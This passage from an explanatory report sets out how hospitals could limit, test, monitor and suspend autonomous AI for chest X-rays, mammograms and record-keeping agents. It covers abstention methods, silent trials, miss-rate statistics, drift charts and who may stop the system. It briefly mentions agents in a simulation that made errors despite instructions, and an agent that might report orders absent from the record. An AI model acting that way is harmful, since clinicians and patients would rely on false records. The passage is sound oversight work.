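Eminovic and colleagues also recommend human confirmation before a task is closed, but their simulation had no human reviewers, so the number of errors a reviewer would catch is unknown. The experiments on automation bias in mammography suggest that reviewers may accept some of the agent's errors. If the screen shows only the entry and the source the agent cited, the family doctor's letter about the MRI will appear to support closing the follow-up. The reviewer also needs to see that the record contains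 no MRI report.

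## How should the limits be set before the system goes live?

A hospital that takes 250 chest X-rays a day might want AI to report 100 of them as normal without a radiologist reading them. Even if the product has the right certificate and national rules permit this, the hospital still has to decide which X-rays the AI may report, what else it may do, when it must pass an X-ray to a radiologist and how many important misses it may make. The hospital should write these limits down before it sees how the product performs on its own patients, because a team that already knows the results can choose limits that the product meets.

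### Which X-rays may the AI report?

The hospital should use the system only for the intended purpose stated in the system's certificate, and only on the kinds of patients included in the supporting studies. The hospital can choose a narrower group of patients.

In their Dutch study, Schalekamp and colleagues excluded bedside X-rays, X-rays of children and images that didn't show the whole chest, which made up 410 of 2,080 X-rays (20%). The same exclusions would leave the example hospital with about 200 eligible X-rays a day. The software in the study classified 19% of eligible X-rays as normal at its conservative operating point and 45% at its default one, which would mean 38 or 90 normal reports a day at the hospital. To reach 100, the hospital would need healthier patients than those in the study or an operating point looser than the default, and a manager who starts from that target will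 be tempted to loosen the operating point.

The hospital also has to check which images the software analyses. About 95% of the cases in the Dutch study included a second X-ray taken from the side, which the software did not analyse. This matters little when a radiologist reads every study, but if the software could report a study as normal on its own, nobody would look at the side view. A hospital with similar software should send those studies to a radiologist or stop taking side views it doesn't need.

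Some rules on image quality are easy to automate. A test at East Kent Hospitals in England, described in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays*, accepted only frontal images with at least 1,440 × 1,440 pixels and 10 shades of grey. An ordinary digital X-ray has a thousand or more shades, so the rule on shades would exclude only badly damaged files. The test also excluded incomplete views of the chest and images with too much motion blur. In daily work, the radiographer could check for both before sending the image.

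For the example hospital, the rule might read:

- The patient is an adult outpatient, and a listed machine running a listed software version took the X-ray.
- The study has a frontal view only, and the radiographer has confirmed that it is sharp and shows the whole chest.
- The request form is complete and mentions no warning symptoms, recent chest surgery or known chest disease.
- Any other X-ray goes to a radiologist, including one with missing information.

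The rule should also state what the product means by "normal", and Nash and colleagues want manufacturers to disclose the criteria they used.

### Which actions need a human first?

The FDA's discussion paper ranks software by how independently it acts and by the consequences of a wrong output. Lenz compares this with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the severity of harm with its probability. A hospital also needs to know whether staff can undo an error and whether anyone would notice it in time. The table assigns permission on that basis.

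| How severe could an error be? | Can staff undo it? | Would anyone notice in time? | Permission | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | Yes | The AI may act alone | Flagging a scan; asking a colleague to clarify a document |
| Minor | Yes | Perhaps not | The AI may act alone, and staff check a sample | Reminding a clinic about a scan it has already booked |
| Serious | Partly | Yes, within a fixed time | The AI may act alone within caps | Moving a suspected bleed up the worklist |
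| Serious | Yes, before signing | Only if a human searches for it | A human approves each action | Drafting a report |
| Serious | Partly | Probably not | A human approves each action until a trial has met the tolerance | Reporting an X-ray as normal; closing a follow-up |
| Serious | No | Yes or no | The AI may not act | Permanently deleting a signed report; starting a treatment |

Severity here means the harm from the worst plausible error, since most wrong outputs do little harm. The third column should include only checks that will happen anyway. A radiologist will still open a study that was ranked wrongly, because the worklist has a maximum wait, but a family doctor who receives a false normal report may have no reason to question it.

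The hospital should enforce these permissions through the software's access rights. If an agent's account lacks the right to close a follow-up, the agent can't close one, whatever its language model generates. Instructing the model not to do so is weaker protection, as the errors in the Charité simulation showed.

Any radiologist or radiographer should be able to tighten a limit or stop the AI immediately. Loosening a limit should require signatures from a named clinical lead and someone outside the radiology department, as well as new test results. Neither the vendor nor an agent should have access to the settings.

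These suggestions rest on little direct evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services oversee AI after installation, found few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models. The American College of Radiology envisages a programme to accredit radiology practices for overseeing AI before, during and after deployment. Accreditation would at least give hospitals a common set of rules to test.

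### How can an AI system decline to decide?

An AI abstains when it passes a study to a human instead of deciding. The simplest method uses score bands, where the AI treats low scores as normal and high scores as abnormal, and abstains in between. For autonomous normal reports, only the lower cut-off matters, because a radiologist reads everything above it. A score band guarantees nothing by itself, because a score of 0.02 doesn't mean a 2% chance of disease unless someone has checked the scores against local X-rays.

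The best cut-off depends on the cost of human review and on how often humans err, which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes in its calculation. In a simple version, suppose the hospital considers one important miss as bad as 1,000 unnecessary reviews, and its radiologists catch 80% of the findings the AI would miss. A review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an important miss is above 1 in 800. If the radiologists caught only half, the threshold would be 1 in 500.

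A second method is to run several models and have the system abstain when they disagree, as the Moscow researchers proposed for chest X-rays. Agreement does not guarantee a correct reading, because models trained on the same images may miss the same tumours.

A third method looks for unfamiliar images. The software measures features such as brightness and texture and calculates how far the image lies from a reference set. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

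d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the list of the image's features, μ is their average in the reference set and Σ describes how they vary together. A combination of features that is rare in the reference set gives a large distance even if each feature is ordinary. If the threshold for abstaining is the 95th percentile of the reference distances, the software will abstain on about 5% of familiar images, or 12 or 13 of the example hospital's 250 a day. It is not guaranteed to catch unfamiliar images. Features of the whole image should reveal a new scanner setting more readily than a small, unusual tumour in an otherwise ordinary X-ray.

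Conformal prediction is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. For a 90% guarantee, it works as follows:

1. The hospital collects X-rays with known answers that the model didn't learn from.
2. For each one, the software calculates how poorly the correct answer fits the model's output.
3. It finds the level of misfit that about 90% of these X-rays stay below.
4. For a new X-ray, it keeps every answer, "normal" or "abnormal", whose misfit is below that level. The AI may act if one answer remains and abstains otherwise.

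Over many X-rays, the remaining answers will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This is guaranteed only if the new X-rays are exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning they behave like further draws from the same pool. A new scanner or a different group of patients can break this condition.

The guarantee is also weaker than it appears for the cases that the AI decides. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used the method to predict premature birth from the electrical activity of the womb. The software kept the correct answer in about 90% of cases, but in 72.7% of cases it kept both possible answers, which can't be wrong. The errors, about 10% of all cases, must therefore fall among the 27.3% with a single answer, so more than a third of the actual decisions would have been wrong.

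For normal reports, the hospital should ask for a separate guarantee for X-rays with important findings. Otherwise, if fewer than 10% of X-rays had an important finding, the AI could reach 90% overall and still miss every one. Suppose 25 of the 250 daily X-rays contain an important finding. A 99% guarantee for this group would allow one miss every four days, or 2.5 per 1,000 normal reports. To reach 1 per 1,000, the hospital would need a 99.6% guarantee, which requires at least 249 earlier X-rays with important findings. A related method, conformal risk control, can limit a chosen loss directly, such as the rate of missed important findings.

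Hospitals should also check who receives the cases an AI passes on, because an X-ray sent to a folder nobody opens is less likely to be read than one left in the ordinary worklist. *ConfTriage* (2026), which assesses lung nodules on CT, offers "selective specialist deferral", but the specialist is another AI model. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that abstention is valuable when it comes with a fallback that suits the workflow.

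### AT-CXR: an agent that can abstain

*AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines the first three methods in an agent that sorts chest X-rays by whether they show pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). A model first estimates the probability of oedema, and the software calculates the Mahalanobis distance to check whether the image is unfamiliar. If it is, or if the probability is below 0.60, a fixed rule stops the agent from accepting the result immediately.

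The agent can then run the model again on slightly rotated or otherwise altered copies of the image, and accept the result if the answers hardly vary. It can also run four models and accept the result if at least three give the same answer. As a last resort, it uses a general model that processes both images and text. The agent always abstains after this step, because the general model is less accurate than the specialised ones. The X-ray goes into a folder for human review with a suggested answer, and the software records every score, threshold and tool it used.

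The researchers tested two ways of choosing the next step, a language model and a fixed sequence, on 1,000 X-rays from a public collection. Half of the X-rays were labelled as showing oedema.

| System | Accuracy on all X-rays | Errors in the most confident 80% | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, language model chooses | 95.3% | 1.4% | 3.3 seconds |
| Agent, fixed sequence | 93.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 seconds |
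| Best single model | 87.8% | 6.5% | not reported |

Checking uncertain cases clearly helped in this test. The language model's advantage over the fixed sequence was about 15 X-rays, which is smaller than the variation between the test's five rounds. The fixed sequence looks like the better choice for a hospital because staff can predict and audit it.

The results are far from sufficient for autonomous reporting. An error rate of 1.4% means 14 errors per 1,000 X-rays, although these include false alarms as well as misses. The accuracy figures also count the suggested answers for X-rays that the agent passed to a human, and Li and colleagues don't report how often it did so. Like Aidoc's dissection detector, the agent looks for only one condition, so a negative result doesn't mean the X-ray is normal. Oedema is also much less common in a real worklist than in this test, so the error rates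 would differ there.

Some of the limits are also weaker than they look. One of the four committee members is the model that made the first estimate, so the committee is not fully independent of that estimate. An unfamiliar image can still be accepted if the model's answer stays stable on altered copies, but a model can be consistently wrong about images unlike those it learned from. A hospital should send every unfamiliar image to a human. It would also need a much stricter threshold than 0.60, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

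The design has one feature worth copying. The rule that blocks a direct acceptance is ordinary code outside the language model, so the model's output can't override it.

### What should the tolerance be?

The example hospital sets its tolerance at 1 important miss per 1,000 autonomous normal reports. At 100 reports a day, this allows about 36 misses a year. Storey and colleagues found a rate of about 2.5 per 1,000 in the NHS silent trial, which would mean about 91 misses a year at this hospital.

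A tolerance for misses per normal report isn't enough, because when most patients are healthy, software can meet it while missing many of the abnormal images. In the Indian study that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, the software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but it labelled so many X-rays normal that exactly 1 in 1,000 of those was a miss. The hospital should therefore also set a minimum sensitivity for important findings.

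No number of checked X-rays can prove that the AI never misses anything, and radiologists could not meet that standard either. Requiring perfection therefore in effect rules out autonomous reporting, which is a defensible choice for a hospital with enough radiologists.

The average radiologist is a fairer comparison. Nash and colleagues propose that an autonomous system should perform no worse than the Royal College of Radiologists' standards for chest X-ray reporting. A hospital would still have to turn those standards into a miss rate and measure its own radiologists in the same way as the AI, which takes a large study. If both missed 1 per 1,000, experts would have to re-read roughly 12,000 normal reports from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI's miss rate was at most 1 per 1,000 higher than the radiologists'.

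Supporters of autonomous reporting often compare it with current delays. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. A slightly higher miss rate might be acceptable if the alternative is a month without a report, but most of the patients who gain from shorter waits are not the ones whose cancers the AI misses.

In ten days, the example hospital takes 2,500 X-rays and, at its tolerance, misses one important finding. Suppose this is a lung cancer diagnosed about 139 days late, the difference in LungIMPACT between cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed and those that both noticed. At that trial's cancer rate, about 14 other patients in the same ten days would have lung cancer. As a rough estimate, each would need a diagnosis about ten days sooner to make up for the one delay. Prioritisation in LungIMPACT brought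 the median diagnosis forward by only two days, which could have been chance. This estimate also treats many short delays as equal to one long one, so it probably understates the harm of the miss.

A hospital that relies on this argument should therefore show that its reporting backlog delays treatment, and its permission for autonomous reports should end once the backlog is cleared.

The vendor and the radiology managers should supply the figures, but both benefit from a looser tolerance, so neither should choose it alone. In the UK, the national group that Nash and colleagues propose could set an upper limit, and each hospital could choose a stricter one. The group would include doctors who request scans, who have a particular interest because they will act on any false normal report.

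### How many X-rays do experts have to check?

In a silent trial, the hospital collects the X-rays that the AI would have reported as normal, and experts re-read them. If the true miss rate were 1 per 1,000, the chance of finding no misses in 3,000 X-rays would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Finding none therefore puts a 95% upper bound of about 1 per 1,000 on the miss rate. At 100 such X-rays a day, collecting 3,000 takes 30 days.

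Each miss that the experts find raises the number of X-rays required for the same upper bound. The last column shows the probability that a very good product, with a true rate of 1 miss per 4,000, passes a test of that size.

| Misses allowed | X-rays to check | Days at 100 a day | Chance that the very good product passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30 | 47% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 48 | 67% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63 | 79% |
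| 3 | 7,750 | 78 | 87% |

This product would fail the 30-day trial more than half the time, even though its miss rate is only a quarter of the tolerated rate. The hospital would do better to plan for 7,750 X-rays and allow up to three misses. It must choose the trial size in advance, because starting with 3,000 and moving down a row after each miss raises the chance of passing a product with a true miss rate of 1 per 1,000 from 5% to about 11%.

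The calculation assumes that the experts find every important miss. If they find only 80%, the zero-miss test needs 3,750 X-rays instead of 3,000. Experts may also search less carefully if they know that the AI labelled every image normal, so the hospital should mix in some that it labelled abnormal. At two minutes each, re-reading 3,000 X-rays takes 100 hours and re-reading 7,750 takes about 258, not counting the abnormal ones mixed in.

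The result also applies only to the mix of patients and machines in the trial. If one machine supplies 300 of the 3,000 X-rays and the experts find no misses among them, the upper bound on that machine's miss rate is 10 per 1,000. The same problem arises with small groups of patients, and Nash and colleagues note that some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups. One hospital can't rule out a moderately higher miss rate in a small group, but several hospitals using the same product and settings could combine their results.

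### From silent trial to full use

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running these trials. The international project CANAIRI is preparing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

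Hospitals often use the silent phase to adjust the software as well as to test it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which results from the silent phase helped staff to choose the settings and prepare a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe to use. This is a good use of the results, but the same results can't also prove that the chosen settings meet the tolerance. The hospital should finalise the settings, then start counting again with new X-rays.

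Oxipit says the analysis of a hospital's past X-rays takes three weeks to three months and is followed by two more stages. ChestLink first runs in the background while company and hospital staff review its disagreements with radiologists. It then reports X-rays on its own, with regular audits.

The last step is a large one, because doctors go from never seeing the AI's results to depending on them. A silent trial can't show whether reports reach the right clinic, whether the label "AI-generated" survives in the family doctor's software or whether doctors misunderstand it. The example hospital could add two stages to catch such problems:

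1. **Past X-rays.** The hospital chooses the exclusions and the operating point.
2. **Silent trial.** It fixes the settings, and experts check 7,750 new X-rays that the AI calls normal.
3. **Provisional results.** Doctors see the AI's normal result immediately, and a radiologist still reports every X-ray by the next day, much as at the Singapore polyclinic.
4. **Limited autonomy.** The AI reports 10 X-rays a day for one clinic, and a radiologist re-reads all of them within a day of the report.
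5. **Full use.** The AI reports up to 100 a day, and radiologists re-read a random sample.

At 10 reports a day, stage 4 would take 300 days to reach 3,000 reports, so it can't confirm the miss rate. It tests whether the hospital can deliver, question and correct these reports. The hospital should decide beforehand what results would justify moving on, such as every report reaching the right doctor with its label intact, rather than moving on because the project plan's date has arrived.

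An agent can go through similar stages. In a silent trial, it would write its proposed entries to a separate log while staff make the real ones, and clinicians would compare the two. Next, a human would approve each entry before the agent saves it. Hospitals should expect to stay at this approval stage for some time, because Fan and colleagues found mostly benchmarks and simulations in their review of medical agents.

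A new software version should return to stage 2. If the vendor updates the product every three months and each silent trial takes 78 days, the AI would work on its own for only about two weeks between trials. The contract should therefore let the hospital keep a tested version for at least a year, unless a safety fault makes an update urgent. The hospital can also shorten later trials by running the new version on the X-rays that experts have already read, provided the vendor has never had access to them.

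## When should the system be suspended, and how soon would a fault show?

A silent trial measures the AI's performance on the patients, machines and software the hospital has at the time. This performance may change (drift) if the hospital later replaces a scanner, opens a new clinic or accepts an update. The hospital therefore has to choose suspension thresholds before the system goes live. These are the values of monitored signals at which the AI is no longer allowed to act.

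Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. They argue that a change in the data and a fall in performance need separate statistical tests. A fall in performance can also take much longer to detect. A hospital can notice within a day that the AI is calling far more X-rays normal than usual, but may take months to notice that it is missing more tumours.

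### Signals that arrive within a day

The simplest check is whether every study sent to the AI comes back with a result. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms it built itself. For two of them, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. In the other, a change to the computer systems had disconnected the algorithm.

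If an autonomous reporting system stops in this way, the X-rays stay in the worklist. A triage system that stops is more dangerous, because a scan the AI never analysed can look the same as one it analysed and didn't flag. Several times a day, the hospital should compare the number of studies sent to the AI with the number of results it returned, and the worklist should mark studies that the AI has not analysed.

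New equipment is just as easy to detect, because the image file normally records the scanner model and its software version. The Mayo Clinic's monitoring raises an alert when a new scanner model appears. The example hospital's rules go further and send any X-ray from an unlisted machine or software version to a radiologist, so protection starts with the first image. This protection fails if someone changes an image-processing setting that the file doesn't record.

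Staff may also miss a pattern across individual faults. At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed, and each failure looked unique. Only the annual review showed that many came from a new type of CT scanner, whose images could be too large or too finely sliced for the algorithm. A weekly count of failures for each scanner would probably have revealed this sooner.

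The AI's scores can reveal changes that the image file doesn't record. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the tests the Mayo Clinic uses, compares two sets of values by finding the share of each set below every possible cut-off and taking the largest difference. If it compared each day's scores from 250 X-rays with a large reference set from the silent trial, a difference of about 12 percentage points would arise by chance roughly once a year. The test can detect a shift in the scores even if few X-rays have crossed the operating point.

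### Charts for the share called normal

The example hospital takes 250 chest X-rays a day, and the AI calls about 100 of them (40%) normal. A control chart plots this share each day, with a centre line at the usual value p and limits above and below it. For n X-rays a day, the usual limits are:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the share varies by chance. Here it is 3.1 percentage points, so the limits are 30.7% and 49.3%. Chance alone will put the share outside these limits about once a year.

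Suppose a new image-processing setting makes faint shadows harder to see, and the share of images called normal rises to 55%. That is almost five standard deviations above the usual value, and the chart has a 96% chance of signalling on the first day. The hospital's cap of 100 AI reports a day would limit the number of patients affected, but some of those reports could already be wrong by the time the chart signals.

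Holding each day's normal reports until someone has checked the chart in the evening would prevent even this. Outpatients would wait a few hours longer for a normal result, a short delay compared with waiting days for a radiologist.

A control chart judges each day separately, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the share rose from 40% to 44%, the chart would take 23 days on average to signal. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excess instead:

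Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which today's share exceeds the usual one. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the chart signals when the total S passes a limit h. With the common choices k = 0.5 and h = 5, the hospital would subtract 104 from the number of X-rays the AI calls normal each day, add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero, and act when the total passes 39. If the share is 44%, the AI calls 110 X-rays a day normal, so the total grows by about 6 a day and passes 39 in about a week.

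A second total can detect a falling share. With both in use, the CUSUM would give a false alarm about once every 15 months. Lowering h from 5 to 4 would shorten the delay from seven days to about six, but false alarms would come every five or six months. Prathapan, a research fellow at the FDA, has described a tool called AIM-CU for managing this trade-off. The user chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the tool calculates the chart's settings and the expected delay for a given change in performance.

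The hospital should run both charts, because the CUSUM would usually need a second day to detect the jump to 55%.

These calculations assume that the share varies from day to day only by chance, but a Tuesday clinic for smokers or a wave of influenza also changes it. If the true standard deviation were twice as large, the control limits would have to widen to about 21% and 59%, and detecting the jump would take three or four days. The hospital should therefore base its limits on the variation seen in the silent trial and keep separate charts for clinics that differ greatly.

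### Drift in breast screening and chest X-rays

One of the clearest examples of drift comes from a Scottish breast screening service. Researchers ran a commercial AI system on the service's stored mammograms from 2016 to 2019. The AI's monthly recall rate would have been 8% to 13% before a software upgrade to the mammography machines and 24% to 39% afterwards. The first radiologist's recall rate hardly changed, and the AI software was the same throughout.

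That upgrade would have sent too many women for further tests, which staff would soon have noticed. A change that lowered the scores would be more dangerous in an autonomous system, because the system would clear more abnormal mammograms and no radiologist would look at them.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI silently on 9,266 women's examinations at 12 London screening sites. They had set the operating point using older data, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

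Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so the researchers used recall as a substitute. Their limits were that the AI should recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader, and that the number of disputed cases should rise less than 2.5-fold. After they changed the operating point, the AI recalled 6.7% of women at the first service and 10% at the second, while the human rate was 4.7% at both, so the second service was still well outside the recall limit.

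The AI still ranked mammograms by suspicion as accurately as before, but its scores had shifted. Moving the cut-off can correct much of a shift like this. Kelly and colleagues think newer machines contributed. In their older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer.

The human readers had changed too, becoming less likely to recall healthy women. A limit based on the difference between AI and radiologists can therefore be crossed even when the AI is stable. Results also varied considerably from week to week, and the trial included only 73 cancers, too few to show whether the AI had begun to miss more of them.

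Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested monitoring software on stored chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. They ran two commercial AI products and kept a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for each finding, adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each chart was designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report the finding. Four charts signalled, including one for a mass in the centre of the chest.

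Those signals may be false alarms. The researchers set each chart's limit to give a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 40 charts would produce two on average. Neither vendor updated its AI during the study, and the researchers did not introduce any faults, so the study shows that the charts can run but not that they catch a real fault. Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform, took part in the research. An independent test should introduce known faults into stored data and measure how long the charts take to signal.

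Luis and colleagues also lost some of their monitoring data because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted it from the second trust. A hospital needs to keep these records much longer, because an audit may not find the first miss within 30 days.

### How an audit finds missed findings

A different fault could raise the rate of important misses from 1 to 5 per 1,000 AI-only reports. At 100 reports a day, that would mean a miss every two days instead of every ten. The extra misses would add only 0.4 a day to the number of X-rays called normal, so a chart of the daily share called normal would not reveal them.

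Radiologists can find the AI's misses only by re-reading the images. If they check a random 5% of those the AI reported as normal, or five a day, they will find one miss about every 40 days on average. About 20 misses will have occurred in that time. There is a 37% chance that they will find no misses in 40 days and a 5% chance that they will find none in 120.

The average number of misses before an audit finds one depends only on the share of reports that radiologists re-read. If they re-read one report in 20, they find on average one miss in 20. A worse fault reaches 20 misses sooner. A hospital that wants to find a fault after about five misses has to re-read 20% of the reports.

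A single miss doesn't prove that anything has changed, because at the tolerated rate the 5% audit would still find one every 200 days. A CUSUM for yes-or-no results can weigh the evidence. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, which concerns the monitoring of surgeons, gives the amounts to add to the running total:

- ln(θ₁ / θ₀) for a miss
- ln((1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₀)) for a correct report

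Here θ₀ is the tolerated miss rate and θ₁ is the rate the hospital wants to detect. With rates of 0.001 and 0.005, each miss adds 1.61 to the chart's running total and each correct report subtracts 0.004. If the limit is 2, one miss alone never triggers a signal, but a second miss within about 300 re-read reports does.

The next table compares this chart with a rule triggered by the first miss. The comparison assumes that radiologists re-read the sample on the same day and recognise every important miss.

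| Reports re-read a day | When the hospital acts | Average time between false alarms | Average delay at 5 misses per 1,000 | Misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | First miss | 200 days | 40 days | 20 |
| 5 | CUSUM | about 950 days | 91 days | 45 |
| 20 | First miss | 50 days | 10 days | 5 |
| 20 | CUSUM | about 240 days | 23 days | 11 |
| 100 | First miss | 10 days | 2 days | 1 |
| 100 | CUSUM | 48 days | 5 days | 2 |

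A radiologist would need about 40 minutes a day to re-read 20 reports at two minutes each. Re-reading all 100 would catch the fault in days but would use up the time that autonomous reporting was supposed to save.

It would be better to start with a small audit and, after the first miss, have a radiologist read every X-ray the AI labels normal over the next ten days. Those 1,000 X-rays would contain about five misses if the miss rate had risen to 5 per 1,000 and about one if it hadn't. If the hospital suspended the AI after finding three or more misses, it would have an 8% chance of suspending a system that was still within tolerance and a 12% chance of keeping a faulty one. Patients would be much safer during those ten days because the radiologist could catch what the AI missed.

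A second AI product could also help choose which X-rays to re-read. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a similar idea for software that detects brain bleeds, in which a group of models provides a measure of confidence in each result. In the example hospital, a sudden rise in disagreements between the two products would show on the first day. The random audit would still be needed to find tumours that both products miss.

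Complaints and later diagnoses reveal faults even more slowly. Nash and colleagues expect adverse-event reports to be insufficient on their own, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. They still want local and national procedures for collecting these reports, since a pattern may appear only across several hospitals. A cancer missed on a chest X-ray can take months to come to light, and interval cancers in breast screening can take years. A hospital may withdraw a product because of such evidence, but the evidence comes too late to limit the damage from a new fault.

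### Faults that would not show in time

Failed processing, an unlisted machine or a large change in the share of images the system calls normal can trigger suspension within a day or two. The 5% audit takes longer, so any hospital that relies on it accepts that a rise in misses may harm about 20 patients before anyone has evidence of it. At the tolerated rate, the hospital already expects about 36 misses a year. If another 20 would be unacceptable, it needs a larger audit or shouldn't allow autonomous reports.

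Some faults would escape the charts and the audit for much longer. The AI might start to miss small tumours while raising more false alarms about old scars, leaving the daily share unchanged. A fault might also affect only one machine. If that machine supplies 10 of the 100 normal reports a day and its miss rate rises to 5 per 1,000, the 5% audit will find one of its misses about every 400 days.

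A chart compares the AI's current performance with its earlier results, so it can't reveal a weakness that was already present in the silent trial. An audit can also miss problems, because it won't find tumours that both the AI and the expert overlook. To find those tumours, the hospital has to link its reports to a cancer registry and wait for later diagnoses.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested drift monitors in a simulation with mental-health data rather than medical images. The share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable warning, and they had raised occasional alerts before the drift began. A detector that used the true outcomes raised an alert soon after the fall when it received them immediately. When they arrived months or years late, as is realistic in mental health,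 it raised no alert before the simulation ended.

### What Vara has disclosed about ATMON

Vara's certified product for reporting normal mammograms includes an automatic suspension system called ATMON. Vara says ATMON tracks each site's operating point, changes in mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these signals move outside "defined limits", it returns the site to full radiologist reading.

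This is a sensible list, and an automatic return to radiologists is safer than an email that may go unread over a weekend. But neither Vara's press release nor its blog post specifies the value of any limit, how often false alarms occur, how long a signal must stay outside its limit before the site switches back, or who may restart autonomous reporting. The notified body presumably examined these details before certifying the product, but a screening programme can't judge them from what Vara has published.

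So there is only Vara's word that ATMON detects a loss of performance in time. Vara bases this claim on seven years of monitoring every case since its first clinical use in Germany in 2019. During those years, radiologists also read the mammograms, so Vara could compare the AI's readings with theirs. It can't make that comparison for the mammograms that the AI now reports alone.

The cancer detection rate is also a weak safeguard. An average site in PRAIM screened about 1,900 women a month and found about 12 cancers, but chance alone could make that number as low as 6 or as high as 19. If the AI reported normal mammograms without a radiologist at such a site, and a fault tripled the number of cancers it cleared, the site would miss one more cancer about every three months at PRAIM's rates, and nobody could distinguish that from chance.

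A programme should ask Vara for the limits, the false-alarm rate and the results of tests with deliberate faults. It should also run its own random audit, whatever ATMON reports.

### Signals for flags, drafts and agents

When the AI prioritises scans, the radiologist's report shows within hours or days whether each flag was right and which bleeds the AI missed. The hospital can therefore chart misses and false alarms without a special audit. If the miss rate exceeds its limit, the AI should stop reordering the worklist.

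When the system drafts reports, the radiologist's agreement is a less reliable signal, as the acceptance rates for drafts showed. In the study by Luis and colleagues, four readers at one trust accepted or rejected AI results over ten sessions. The fitted trend in agreement rose from about 71% to 83%, although no single reader's chart crossed its limit. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they could not tell whether the rise reflected justified trust or automation bias. After a rise like this, the hospital should arrange a blind re-reading of signed reports and suspend drafting if it finds more errors.

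Staff should suspend an agent immediately if it even once reports an order that doesn't exist in the record or writes to the wrong patient's record. The hospital can also chart how many follow-ups the agent proposes to close each day and how often safeguards block it. A suspended agent should lose permission to write, but it may keep reading documents and sending questions to staff. If the supplier changes the underlying language model, the agent should also lose permission to write until the hospital has tested it again.

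### Who can stop the system?

General advice on monitoring leaves most of these details to the hospital. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have a clear owner and "stop rules". *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists possible responses to a drop in performance, from reviewing the system to withdrawing it, and bases the choice on the level of risk. The next table shows one way the example hospital could turn this advice into rules for autonomous normal reports.

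| Response | Trigger | What changes | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The daily share is more than two standard deviations from usual, or a doctor questions a normal report | The AI continues, and a named radiologist investigates by the next working day | The monitoring software or any member of staff |
| Narrower permission | A machine or its software is not on the list, or failures cluster on one machine | Radiologists read every X-ray from that machine | The monitoring software, or any radiologist or radiographer |
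| Narrower permission | The audit finds one important miss | Radiologists read every X-ray for ten days | The radiologist who runs the audit |
| Suspension | The daily share crosses a control limit, either CUSUM signals, the ten-day check finds three misses, the AI's version changes without notice or the monitoring stops working | The AI issues no reports, and radiologists read every X-ray | The monitoring software, or any radiologist or radiographer |

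The alert would occur by chance about once every three weeks, which is tolerable because it takes only a few minutes to check. Automatic suspension requires stronger evidence because it leaves radiologists with about 100 more X-rays to read each day. The last trigger, missing chart data, is easy to forget, but without that data nobody can tell whether the AI is working properly, so it should lose permission to report.

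The vendor should also be able to request suspension, for example after finding a fault at another hospital. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that manufacturers and hospitals divide their monitoring duties explicitly, partly through the purchase contract. The contract should require the vendor to warn every customer of a fault within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, but it shouldn't let the vendor overrule a suspension.

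A signal doesn't prove that the AI has become worse. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a paper on monitoring births, recommends checking the data for errors before investigating anything else. A hospital can suspend the AI before making this check. A false alarm would then take up some hours of the radiologists' time, whereas leaving a faulty system on during the investigation could delay a patient's care by months.

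### Conditions for restarting

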